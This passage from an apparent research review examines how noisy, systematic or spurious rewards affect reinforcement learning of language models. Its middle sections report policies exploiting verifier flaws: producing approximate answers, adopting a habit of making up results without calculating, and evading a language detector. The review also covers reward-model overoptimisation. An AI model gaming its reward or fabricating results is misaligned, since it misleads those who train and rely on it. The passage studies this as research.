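Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for all responses to a question together because they think flips of single responses barely count as noise. They argue that single-response flips would make rewards sparser and slow convergence but hardly change the final result. They give no experiment to support this, and Plesner and colleagues found something different.

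Plesner and colleagues used GRPO to train models on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with three unit tests each. A program's reward was the share of tests it passed. They flipped 10% of the test results in four ways, then graded the models on 90 held-out exercises using the correct test results. Before training, Qwen3 8B scored 0.487 and GLM4 9B scored 0.609. The table gives the best score during training.

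| What one flip changes | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All test results for the whole group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All test results for one response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test's result for one response | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Flipping the rewards for a whole group of responses lowered scores by at most 1.4 points, while flipping them for single responses lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.6 points. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but single-response flips did more harm in both models.

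All four kinds of flip have the same J of 0.8. The difference comes from how GRPO compares responses within a group. Flipping every reward in a group changes the sign of every advantage but not its size, so if a group flips with probability p, the expected advantage is (1 − 2p) times the correct one. If all the responses are equally good, the flip has no effect because the rewards stay equal.

Flipping a single reward can create a false difference between equally good responses. Suppose all eight responses in a group are correct. If each reward has a 10% chance of being flipped, there is a 57% chance that at least one response loses its reward. If exactly one does, its advantage is −2.65, although it is as good as the other seven. These false differences cancel out over many groups, but they add noise to individual updates. They also become more common as the policy improves, because more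 groups contain only correct responses.

The choice of algorithm may explain part of the disagreement with Lv and colleagues. If all four responses to a question are correct and their rewards are all flipped, PPO discourages all four because they fall short of its predicted reward, while GRPO neither encourages nor discourages them. Flipping whole questions is therefore less mild under PPO than under GRPO, and flips of single responses are not necessarily worse than whole-question flips. Neither team compared the two kinds of flip under PPO.

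Plesner and colleagues also varied the rate of whole-group flips for Qwen3 8B, with three to six runs per setting. Averaged over two late evaluations, the loss was under 1 point at flip rates from 5% to 20%, 2.0 points at 30%, and much larger from 40% up. The 95% confidence interval at 20% flips runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a modest loss is possible. At 40% flips, the policy solved 75.6% of exercises on the first try, compared with 81.4% for the policy trained without noise, but the two solved equally many when given 16 tries. The noise seems to have made the policy less reliable without reducing the range of problems it could solve.

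Some of what the policy learned in these runs was formatting. Plesner and colleagues did not apply the flips to the 0.25 penalty for responses without a proper code block, so the policy could learn to format its code even at a 50% flip rate. They say they cannot fully separate gains in formatting from gains in coding.

### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

In all these experiments the errors were random, and the policy could not attract or avoid them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random errors with systematic ones, which occur when an output has a particular feature. The rate of systematic errors can change during training because the policy may learn to produce or avoid that feature.

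The researchers trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B (an open model from the Allen Institute for AI), to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. A program can check the answers exactly. They trained the models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and after 500 steps tested each policy on 500 new problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
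|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing a harmless word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing a word tied to a bad habit | 0.6 | 2.0 |

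Part of each gain comes from steadier output rather than better arithmetic. The untrained Qwen model scored 20.6% with the level of randomness used in training and 53.3% when Egashira and colleagues reduced it. Steadier output may also explain part of the climb from 5% that Lv and colleagues report. If so, the four points lost to reward noise are a larger share of the real improvement in mathematics than they seem.

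Egashira and colleagues conclude that moderate random noise delays training but has little effect on the final result. This fits Qwen's results but understates the harm to OLMo, which lost 13.5 points when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. The formula from Rad and colleagues may explain this loss. At 90% accuracy, J/σ is about 1.0 for a verifier that rejects half of the correct answers and 2.3 for one that accepts half of the wrong ones, so false negatives slow late learning more than false positives do. At 20% accuracy the order reverses, in line with Rad and colleagues' results. Qwen doesn't show the late effect, but its two scores differ by less than two points.

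Systematic false negatives did little damage as long as the policy could avoid them. In the most extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, and at first nearly all correct answers were in English. Qwen and OLMo both still learned the arithmetic after a delay, Qwen by switching to Chinese and OLMo by evading the language detector.

Systematic false positives were much worse. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, the policies learned to produce them, and by about step 50 the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer. Almost every response then earned the same reward, so the policies had little left to learn from. Accuracy levelled off but did not fall, because producing approximate answers still requires real arithmetic. Accuracy reached a similar plateau with the harmless word.

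The other word was part of a habit of making up results without calculating them. The policies adopted the whole habit rather than just inserting the word into good solutions, and their accuracy fell to almost zero.

To predict which features do this, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a feature t:

C(t) = average true advantage of the responses that contain t

"True" means computed from correct rewards. The value is positive when responses with the feature are better than average and negative when they are worse. The other factor is how often the feature appears before training. They tested about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, with one OLMo training run per phrase. Four of them illustrate the pattern.

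| Share of responses with the phrase at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

A phrase correlated with bad responses leads to collapse if it is common. If it is rare, it tends to disappear, because the policy learns to answer correctly before it learns to use the phrase. Phrases correlated with good responses spread along with those responses and lead to a plateau.

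The phrase that brought OLMo down to 2% caused the verifier to accept only about 13% of wrong answers at the start, so J was about 0.87. Random errors with a J of 0.5 left the same model at 80% or above. Ranking the two verifiers by J before training would therefore have rated the more harmful one as better. Egashira and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they restricted the accepted approximate answers to one side of the true value. The verifier then made fewer errors at the start but did more harm, probably because it pushed the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

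An exploitable error also has to produce false rewards reliably to make training collapse. When the word tied to the bad habit received its false reward only 80% of the time, training slowed greatly but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the policies stopped exploiting the error and learned almost normally, probably because once a policy gets more than half its answers right, it earns more reward by solving the problems than by exploiting the error.

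The same error can affect policies differently. An instruction-tuned Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters never used the harmful word during training, so that error had no effect on it. But accepting approximate answers, which only caused a plateau in the other models, made this one collapse at most settings. It could already get nearly correct answers, so rewarding them provided little signal for improvement.

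Using a correct verifier on one of every ten steps restored most of the accuracy lost to plateaus, but preventing collapse required using one on every other step. In most cases the policies kept the rewarded feature and learned to combine it with correct work.

### Wrong labels that match the policy's own mistakes

A verifier also makes errors when its answer key is wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) re-examined a dataset that Shao and colleagues built for *Spurious Rewards* (2025). The dataset's labels were answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had marked wrong, yet the same model still improved considerably when trained on them.

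Zhu and Kang looked at 20 of these labels and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the key listed only one, and sometimes the checker had not recognised an equivalent form of the answer. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers to each problem, compared the labels with that list using a program and a language-model judge, and inspected samples by hand. They then removed 16.4% of the labels, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

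Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining labels with GRPO left it 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than training it on correct labels, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a policy rewarded just for putting an answer in a box. The loss grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%, and there was no threshold below which wrong labels were harmless.

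Wrong labels also shortened the reasoning. Responses to AIME problems averaged 932 tokens (words or pieces of words) after training on wrong labels, compared with 1,343 after training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang attribute this to a loop in which the policy is rewarded for mistakes it already tends to make and stops exploring alternatives. The policy's average reward during training was 149% higher with wrong labels than with correct ones, so the wrong labels were easier to match.

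Zhu and Kang say that earlier findings of robustness are invalid. Their criticism of the mislabelled dataset is fair, but Lv and colleagues used a different kind of error, so both results can be true. Suppose a policy gets a problem right 30% of the time, makes one particular mistake 40% of the time, and gives scattered wrong answers the other 30%. The expected advantages, before dividing by the standard deviation, are as follows.

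| Reward | Correct answer | Common mistake | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct key | +0.70 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Correct key, 40% random flips | +0.14 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Key lists the common mistake | −0.40 | +0.60 | −0.40 |
| Key lists an answer the policy never gives | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Random flips weaken the training signal on every problem but do not reverse it. When a problem's label matches the common mistake, the verifier rejects every correct response, and training strongly encourages that one error. J on that problem is then minus the false-positive rate, or −0.57 here. If 40% of problems had such labels and the rest had correct ones, the average J would be 0.37. This is higher than the 0.2 left by 40% random flips, but training would push the policy the wrong way on the mislabeled problems.

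A wrong label also stays wrong each time the problem comes up, as Zhu and Kang stress when they criticise random flips as a model of real verifiers. Lv and colleagues' experiment barely tests repeated errors, because its 150 steps of 128 questions cover at most 19,200 of the 57,000 problems, so the policy should rarely have seen a question twice. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, by contrast, training went through the wrong labels three times.

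Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label active if the policy can produce it and inactive if it cannot. Inactive labels do not reinforce wrong answers, but they waste samples, and that alone can lower accuracy. Qwen3-4B, trained on 800 problems, averaged 44.5% across six mathematics benchmarks when 10% of the labels were inactive and 36.1% when 50% were.

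Yang and colleagues also found that accuracy on mislabelled problems at first rises about as fast as on correctly labelled ones, but later falls behind. The early rise happens because what the policy learns from correct labels carries over to the mislabelled problems. This may be why a moderate share of wrong labels does limited damage.

In Zhu and Kang's experiment, training on random labels left accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. The labels were plausible answers, such as whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, which a policy will occasionally match by luck. In a group of 16 responses, a single lucky match gets an advantage of about 3.9, so training may have rewarded guessing.

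Errors made by people did similar damage. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected mistakes in 62% of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones. This suggests that using a larger model does not remove the problem.

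### Why Qwen models tolerate more noise than Llama models

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that wrong labels did less harm than Zhu and Kang reported. Rahman and colleagues replaced correct labels with the policy's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models trained on mathematics tolerated this on up to 70% of problems, while Llama's results got worse from 50%. The conflict with Zhu and Kang may come partly from what counts as tolerance, since a loss of a point or two is easy to miss in a training curve. Rahman and colleagues also kept only problems that the policy solved at least once in 16 tries.

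Experiments by Rahman and colleagues suggest that the difference between Qwen and Llama comes mainly from what the models learned before reinforcement learning. On graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data, making 50% of the labels wrong also worsened Qwen's results. Llama models reached their maximum training reward quickly but often gave reasoning that did not support their answers, which Rahman and colleagues interpret as memorising. After training on worked examples of explicit reasoning, Llama-3.2-3B could learn from noisy rewards, which it had failed to do before. Extra pretraining on mathematical text strengthened the effect but could not replace the worked examples.

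This doesn't fully explain why Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell to zero in Lv and colleagues' experiment. Training instability may have contributed. When Plesner and colleagues trained the same model on Python exercises with correct rewards, its score peaked at 0.658 and then fell to 0.505. With 10% whole-group flips, it peaked at 0.651 and ended at 0.542, so flips at that rate were not the main cause of the decline. An accuracy of exactly zero also suggests that the model stopped giving readable answers, since a model that was merely bad at mathematics would still solve some easy problems.

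### How a reward model's errors differ

By injecting errors, researchers can raise the flip rate in steps while keeping everything else the same, so they can attribute the change in accuracy to the errors. The results don't necessarily carry over to learned reward models, although a model that ranks 75% of pairs correctly does match a verifier with 25% random flips by one measure. Given a good and a bad response, both score the good one higher more often than the bad one, by a margin of 50 percentage points. The noisy verifier scores the good response higher 56% of the time and the bad one higher 6% of the time, compared with 75% and 25% for the reward model.

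But the flips don't depend on a response's content, while a reward model's errors are often systematic and vary in size. Egashira and colleagues injected errors closer to a reward model's, but they used only one or two simple rules at a time and rewards of only 0 or 1. A reward model may have many weak, overlapping biases, and no published flip rate describes their combined effect.

Injecting errors also requires a correct reward. Open-ended questions have none, so researchers have to compare imperfect reward models, which usually differ in more than their accuracy.

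## Experiments with rewards that ignore correctness

Researchers can test whether gains from reinforcement learning depend on an accurate reward by training a model on a reward that never checks the answer. If the model's reasoning still improves, the gain cannot come from the reward's accuracy. Some models improve a great deal under such rewards while others get worse, and researchers disagree about why.

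### Rewarding phrases instead of answers

Lv and colleagues built their reasoning pattern reward from 40 phrases that suggest step-by-step reasoning, such as "we know that", "let me check" and "therefore". They chose phrases that were frequent in the outputs of a model they had trained with correct rewards. Each phrase in a response adds 0.025 to the reward, up to a total of 1. (They describe rewarding every appearance, but their sample code counts each phrase once.) To discourage repetition, they subtract a penalty that is roughly the share of 20-word sequences that occur more than once. The reward does not depend on whether the final answer is correct. A response with 12 of the phrases scores 0.30, or 0.20 if a tenth of its sequences are repeats.

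Trained on this reward alone, Qwen-2.5-7B peaked at 70.21% on MATH-500, less than six points below its peak with correct rewards. Its accuracy then fell as its responses exceeded the limit of 4,096 tokens. In one response that Lv and colleagues print, the policy kept reasoning after it had found the right answer. The list of phrases may have encouraged this, because six of the 40 phrases in the sample code, including "not correct", "doesn't work" and "try again", normally follow a failed attempt. A response that solves the problem on the first attempt would normally include none of these six, and so would earn 0.15 less reward than if it included them all.

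Lv and colleagues take this as evidence of elicitation, which is plausible. But the phrases they rewarded came from a policy trained on correct answers, so the reward still contained some information about what works.

The starting accuracy of about 5% also makes the gain look larger than it is. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of 41.6% for the same model before training, with a different prompt. More than half of the rise from 5% to 70% may therefore come from the model adapting to the prompt and the answer format.

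Some of the remaining gain may come from a change of style. Shao and colleagues found that before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B wrote Python code in 92.2% of its MATH-500 responses, although it couldn't run the code. It got 39.9% of those responses right, compared with 61.5% of its plain-language responses. Rewarding phrases like "we know that" could raise accuracy just by moving the policy from code to prose. This is a guess, because Lv and colleagues don't report how often their policy wrote code, and plain-language responses may have been more accurate mainly because the model used them for easier problems.

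### Random and deliberately wrong rewards

Shao and colleagues tested rewards unrelated to good reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 with extra pretraining on mathematics, for 300 steps with GRPO. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
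| One particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Some of the answers labelled wrong turned out to be right when Zhu and Kang later re-examined them. Rewarding answers by coin toss is a much cleaner control. Both of its error rates are 50%, so J is zero and the theory for random errors predicts that the policy will drift in no particular direction. Policies still gained 15 to 20 points eventually when the probability of a reward was changed to 70%, 30% or even 0.1%, though at different speeds. A policy that never received a reward did not change, since its advantages were always zero.

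Other models responded very differently. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse under the random and wrong-answer rewards, and the OLMo models improved substantially only with correct rewards. Smaller models also benefited less. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B needed more than 100 steps to gain from random rewards, and it gained only 4.9 points on AMC, another set of competition problems. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly under every reward except the random one. That exception may explain why Lv and colleagues, who used a general-purpose Qwen model, saw training collapse when they flipped the rewards on half of all questions, which makes J zero just as random rewards do.

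*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post by the same team, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without any extra training, scored 19.4 points higher on MATH-500 with an irrelevant prompt than with its default one. The prompt was meaningless placeholder text of the kind designers use to fill a page. A gain from training that such text can nearly match is unlikely to be new mathematical ability.

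### Clipping and existing habits

Under random rewards, every response has an expected advantage of zero, so if the gains have a consistent direction, it must come from something else in the algorithm. Shao and colleagues think it comes from clipping. With the usual limits, GRPO stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by 20% and stops pushing it down once it has fallen by 20%, but it still applies updates that move the probability back towards its old value.

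*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect of clipping with two tokens. The first starts at a probability of 50%, so its limits are 40% and 60%. The policy can reach both, and their effects roughly balance. The second starts at 85%, so its limits are 68% and 102%. Because a probability can't exceed 100%, GRPO never clips the upward pushes on this token, but it does clip the downward ones below 68%. On average, clipping therefore favours tokens that were already very likely, which strengthens whatever the model did most often before training.

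Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its MATH-500 responses. It got 60.9% of those responses right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training on random rewards raised the share of responses with Python to as much as 95.6%. When Shao and colleagues forced each response to open with a sentence about using Python, the untrained model's accuracy rose by 15.0 points. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points, because code does not help that model.

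Rewarding any response that contains the word "python" also helped the Qwen2.5-Math models but did little for the others. Gupta and Joshi report that rewarding the same word made accuracy collapse in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiment. So the same reward error can help one policy and ruin another, depending on how well the habit it encourages works for that model and task.

Python use explains only some of the gains. Shao and colleagues repeated some runs but withheld the reward from any response that contained the word "Python". Rewarding boxed answers then no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but rewarding wrong answers raised its MATH-500 accuracy as much as before. The researchers suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reward still reinforced reasoning that was mostly sound.

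Experiments on clipping have given conflicting results. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards produced no comparable improvement in 650 steps, although accuracy in some further runs rose or fell by chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, copied most of these settings and found that accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it.

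Chen and colleagues also argue that clipping happens too rarely to teach the model anything. It never affected more than 0.2% of tokens in their runs, and they calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence than it seems, because under random rewards the ordinary part points in a random direction each time and mostly cancels out, while a consistent bias adds up. A bias one-seventeenth as large would exceed the accumulated random part after about 290 independent updates. The conflicting runs are a bigger problem for the clipping explanation. If training on random rewards is close to a random walk, a few runs are not enough to determine which way clipping pushes it.

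### Memorised test problems

Wu and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the Qwen models had already seen the test problems. When given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and gave the correct answer for 53.6%. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen completed none of the LiveMathBench problems published after its release, so skill at guessing how problems end does not explain its MATH-500 results.

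The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B completed 21.2% of the MATH-500 problems in this test. Contamination could therefore have inflated Lv and colleagues' results too, though probably by less than Shao and colleagues' results.

To get a clean test, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions at a time and tested it on 300 others. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and passed the best score it had reached in 16 attempts before this training. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable improvement. When the reward favoured wrong answers, accuracy collapsed quickly.

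Wu and colleagues take this as proof that memorization, not mathematical ability, explains the earlier gains. But the expressions are also harder for the model than most MATH-500 problems. The answers have so many decimals that an exact match is almost impossible, so the correct reward had to give partial credit for close answers. Random rewards might fail here because the problems are new or because they are difficult.

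AIME gives a fairer comparison because the exam has the same format every year. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 10.2 points on the 2024 exam, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 exam, which was written after the model's training data ended, no reward that ignored the answer key changed accuracy by more than 4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better. Each exam has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, but contamination would produce this pattern.

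*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes a mechanism inside the model in which certain layers switch it from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. Its tests treat a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes much of what they are supposed to show.

### Model strength and fit to the task

Chen and colleagues think random rewards help any model already strong on the task. Their main evidence comes from a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. Without clipping, random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, but training then became unstable and accuracy dropped sharply. The model also improved with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not show similar gains, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving when Chen and colleagues switched its training to harder problems from past AIME exams.

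They conclude that contamination cannot explain the gains. The Llama result is weak evidence for this, because they also write that the Llama model's base and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500. A model that reasons at length can also gain accuracy by learning to finish within the length limit, which was 8,192 tokens here.

The theoretical argument by Chen and colleagues also has a gap. Suppose 14 of the 16 responses in a group are correct. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, accurate rewards would give those 14 a combined advantage of 14 × (1 − 14/16) = 1.75. Chen and colleagues show that coin-toss rewards reduce this to zero on average. If only 8 responses are correct, the combined advantage falls from 4 to zero. A strong policy therefore loses less advantage under random rewards, which may explain why its accuracy fluctuates less, but the calculation doesn't show that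 random rewards would improve it.

A more promising idea in the same paper is that clipping makes the policy's outputs less varied. The policy would then tend to settle on its most frequent answer, which would help a strong model that is right 60% of the time but hurt a weak one that usually makes a particular mistake. This cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy also rose in runs without clipping, where outputs became more varied.

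Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested several surprising claims, including that one training example is enough and that rewards need not be very accurate. They measured each model's fit to a task by pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. Many of the surprising results appeared only when the model already had a high pass@k before reinforcement learning. On harder tasks, models learned little from these methods, while ordinary reinforcement learning still worked.

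This finding is compatible with both contamination and model strength, because a memorised answer raises pass@k just as real ability does. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of the gains unresolved, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. More than one explanation could be right, since it is hard to explain the AIME results without contamination, or the effect of the Python sentence without an existing habit.

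### What predicts success before training

Rahman and colleagues looked for properties of the untrained model that predict whether it can learn from weak supervision. They tested noisy rewards, training sets of as few as eight problems, and rewards that the model generates for itself. They recorded when each policy's average training reward first came within 1% of its maximum. Policies that took a long time to reach that point usually generalized to new problems.

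Trained on eight mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to reach this point and gained 29.7 points on MATH-500. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct took 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. Memorised problems may have inflated Qwen's gain, but Qwen also improved more on a set of hard science problems, gaining 10.5 points compared with Llama's 3.9.

The Llama model's responses were more varied than Qwen's throughout training, so trying too few different approaches does not explain its failure. Whether a model's written steps supported its answers did predict success. The worked examples that enabled Llama-3.2-3B to learn from noisy rewards also enabled it to learn under the other two kinds of weak supervision. Training it on the same problems with only the final solutions did not help, which shows that the benefit came from the reasoning and not just from extra practice.

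These results suggest that small size alone does not prevent a model from learning from a poor reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models did better than a Llama model twice their size. But a small model is more likely to lack the necessary ability altogether. On graph puzzles, the smaller models solved nothing in 16 attempts and so had no successes to reward, so Rahman and colleagues used only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

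### Whether training adds abilities or brings them out

If reinforcement learning only elicits abilities a model already has, an untrained model should match a trained one given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues (2025) compared the two. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) summarises the evidence and reports that the gap often shrinks or disappears when both models get the same number of attempts. This suggests that training mostly makes the model choose its better responses more often.

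Such a result is likely when a model gets many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If training raises its success rate on a single attempt to 60%, the model becomes far more useful, but that 96% chance only rises to nearly 100%.

A model given many attempts can also reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. Some researchers therefore count an attempt only if its reasoning is valid and its answer is correct. Tu and colleagues report that trained models often show a larger advantage on this measure.

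Other counterevidence comes from longer training. ProRL (2025), which controls drift and periodically resets training, produced solutions that its developers could not obtain by sampling the model before this training, with the largest gains where that model was weakest. Tu and colleagues think the evidence as a whole favours the view that well-designed training can broaden a model's abilities, but they would treat any claimed gain in reasoning as provisional until someone has checked for contamination and unequal numbers of attempts.

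Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether reinforcement learning only elicits abilities a model already has or also creates new ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of three models trained on self-generated rewards, in which the policies lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained it for only 0.7%, even though their accuracy on a single attempt held steady or rose. This looks like pure elicitation, with some forgetting. However, *Mirage or Method?* found that ordinary reinforcement learning worked even on tasks where the untrained model was weak. That result is hard to attribute to habits the model already had, but it does not prove that training created new abilities, since a weak model may still succeed occasionally.

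Differences between the rewards may explain part of the disagreement. A reward computed from the policy's own answers contains no outside information about which answers are right, so it mainly reinforces the answers the policy already tends to give. Training with a correct reward can make a rare success common, and the policy can then build on it. Over a long enough run, that could produce solutions that the model would almost never have written before this training.

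### When an accurate reward is still needed

Lv and colleagues argue from their results that an accurate reward is not always necessary. Showing that training brings out abilities the model already has doesn't establish this, because the reward still has to favour the useful ability over the model's other habits. A random reward can't do that, so it can only help if the useful habit is already common, as Python was in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When Shao and colleagues trained that model with correct rewards, its use of Python rose, then gradually fell as its plain-language reasoning became more accurate. With random rewards, it kept using Python.

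On MATH-500, random rewards gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B about three quarters of the gain it got from correct rewards. For the OLMo models, almost the whole gain depended on the reward being correct. Someone who tested only the Qwen model could easily conclude that accuracy hardly matters. This risk is real because 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi recommend including random and format rewards as baselines, testing multiple model families, and using test problems newer than the model. The version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at ICML in 2026 also proposes such rewards as a diagnostic control.

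The measured harm from flipped rewards depends on the baseline. Flipping 40% of the rewards lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's peak accuracy by about four points. If the phrase reward, a placebo, is the right baseline, checking answers added less than six points, and the flips removed about two thirds of that gain. If the right baseline is the run with 50% flips, which collapsed, the flips removed very little of it. Peak accuracy also doesn't show that the phrase-trained policy later got worse. Lv and colleagues used the same Qwen model to compare learned reward models, so a small difference between two of those could also mean that improving the policy required little information from either.

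## Reward models of different accuracy and the policies they train

Developers who need a learned reward model can pick one from a public leaderboard, most of which rank models by accuracy. Choosing this way makes sense only if accuracy on the benchmark's responses predicts how good a policy the reward model will train. Several teams have tested this by training the same policy with different reward models. Benchmark accuracy did not reliably predict the quality of the policy, although a large enough drop in accuracy probably does hurt it.

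### Calibration and accuracy on a benchmark

RewardBench 2 is a benchmark that gives a reward model a prompt and four responses, only one of which is correct. *Calibrated Preference Learning*, presented at ICML in 2026, uses it to measure the calibration of reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry formula. The Plackett-Luce model extends that formula to more than two responses:

p(response i is best) = exp(rᵢ) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄)]

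Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, for example, imply probabilities of about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. To get the calibration error, the study pools these probabilities over all prompts and all four positions and sorts them into ten bins.

Well-calibrated reward models tended to be accurate, but the strength of this link varied by subject. It was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic responses, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. The study suggests that quality is a matter of degree in the first two, so a model's confidence can track it, while a small error can ruin a response in the other two. If so, a reward model that is well calibrated overall may still score mathematical reasoning inaccurately.

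Part of the link between calibration and accuracy could be arithmetic. Suppose two reward models always give their first choice a 97% probability of being correct and the other three responses 1% each. If one picks the correct response 80% of the time, its calibration error is 8.5 points. If the other picks it 90% of the time, its error is 3.5 points. So when overconfident models assign the same probabilities, the more accurate one has the lower calibration error. Pooling also hides some of the overconfidence. The first model is 17 points too confident in its first choices, twice its pooled error, because three quarters of the pooled probabilities belong to lower-ranked responses, where its errors are smaller.

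The study leaves the effect of calibration on fine-tuning to future research. The training experiments below don't test it either, because they compare reward models by accuracy and reward variance.

### Overoptimisation and the "accuracy paradox"

Researchers worried early on that a policy would eventually exploit any imperfect reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and training smaller ones on its labels. As a policy trained on a smaller model's scores moved away from its starting point, those scores kept rising, but its scores from the large model rose at first, then levelled off and fell. So a reward model's quality affects both how fast a policy learns and how far it can usefully train, and comparing reward models at only one point in training can miss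 this.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that policies did best with moderately accurate reward models, and worse with the most accurate ones. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older Google language model, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored the relevance, factuality and completeness of the answers. The reward models had trained for different numbers of steps, and their accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality, and 44% to 70% for completeness. To limit reward hacking, the researchers interrupted training when a policy drifted too far from its reference copy. Three other reward models then judged the results.

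Chen and colleagues attribute the paradox to overfitting, meaning that the most accurate reward models had learned their training data too closely. However, they measured accuracy on separate test data, where an overfitted model should do worse. Their explanation makes more sense if the test data resembled the training data but the policy's own answers did not, because a reward model could then improve on the test while getting worse at judging those answers.

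The evidence for the paradox is also weak. The judging models were only 70% to 78% accurate, so small differences between policies are hard to trust. If accuracy made no difference, the most accurate of ten reward models would produce the best policy only one time in ten, so finding that another model came first is only slight evidence that accuracy doesn't matter. The accuracy figures may also be misleading, because a factuality model trained for just two steps already scored about 64%, probably by mostly guessing the more common label.

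Reward variance explains only some of the results. For the smallest T5 model, the best reward models for relevance and completeness gave more varied rewards than the most accurate ones, but the best one for factuality gave less varied rewards. The policies also weren't asked to reason before answering, so at most the experiment shows that the most accurate reward model isn't always the best one in ordinary RLHF.

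### Accuracy on the policy's own responses

Razin and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment to test their theory about reward variance. Like Gao, Schulman and Hilton, they used a strong reward model (here ArmoRM) in place of human judgement, so they could measure the true reward of any response. Their policy was Pythia-2.8B, an open model they had first trained to follow instructions. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that includes responses written by other models. They used 80% of it to train reward models and the rest to train the policy.

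The experiment used six reward models. Five were trained on different mixtures of response pairs, all labeled by ArmoRM. The first used only pairs from the policy itself, and the fifth used only pairs from UltraFeedback. The sixth was ArmoRM with its scores squeezed closer together but kept in the same order, which gave it perfect accuracy but low variance. The table shows measurements taken before the policy was trained, with all the rewards put on the same scale.

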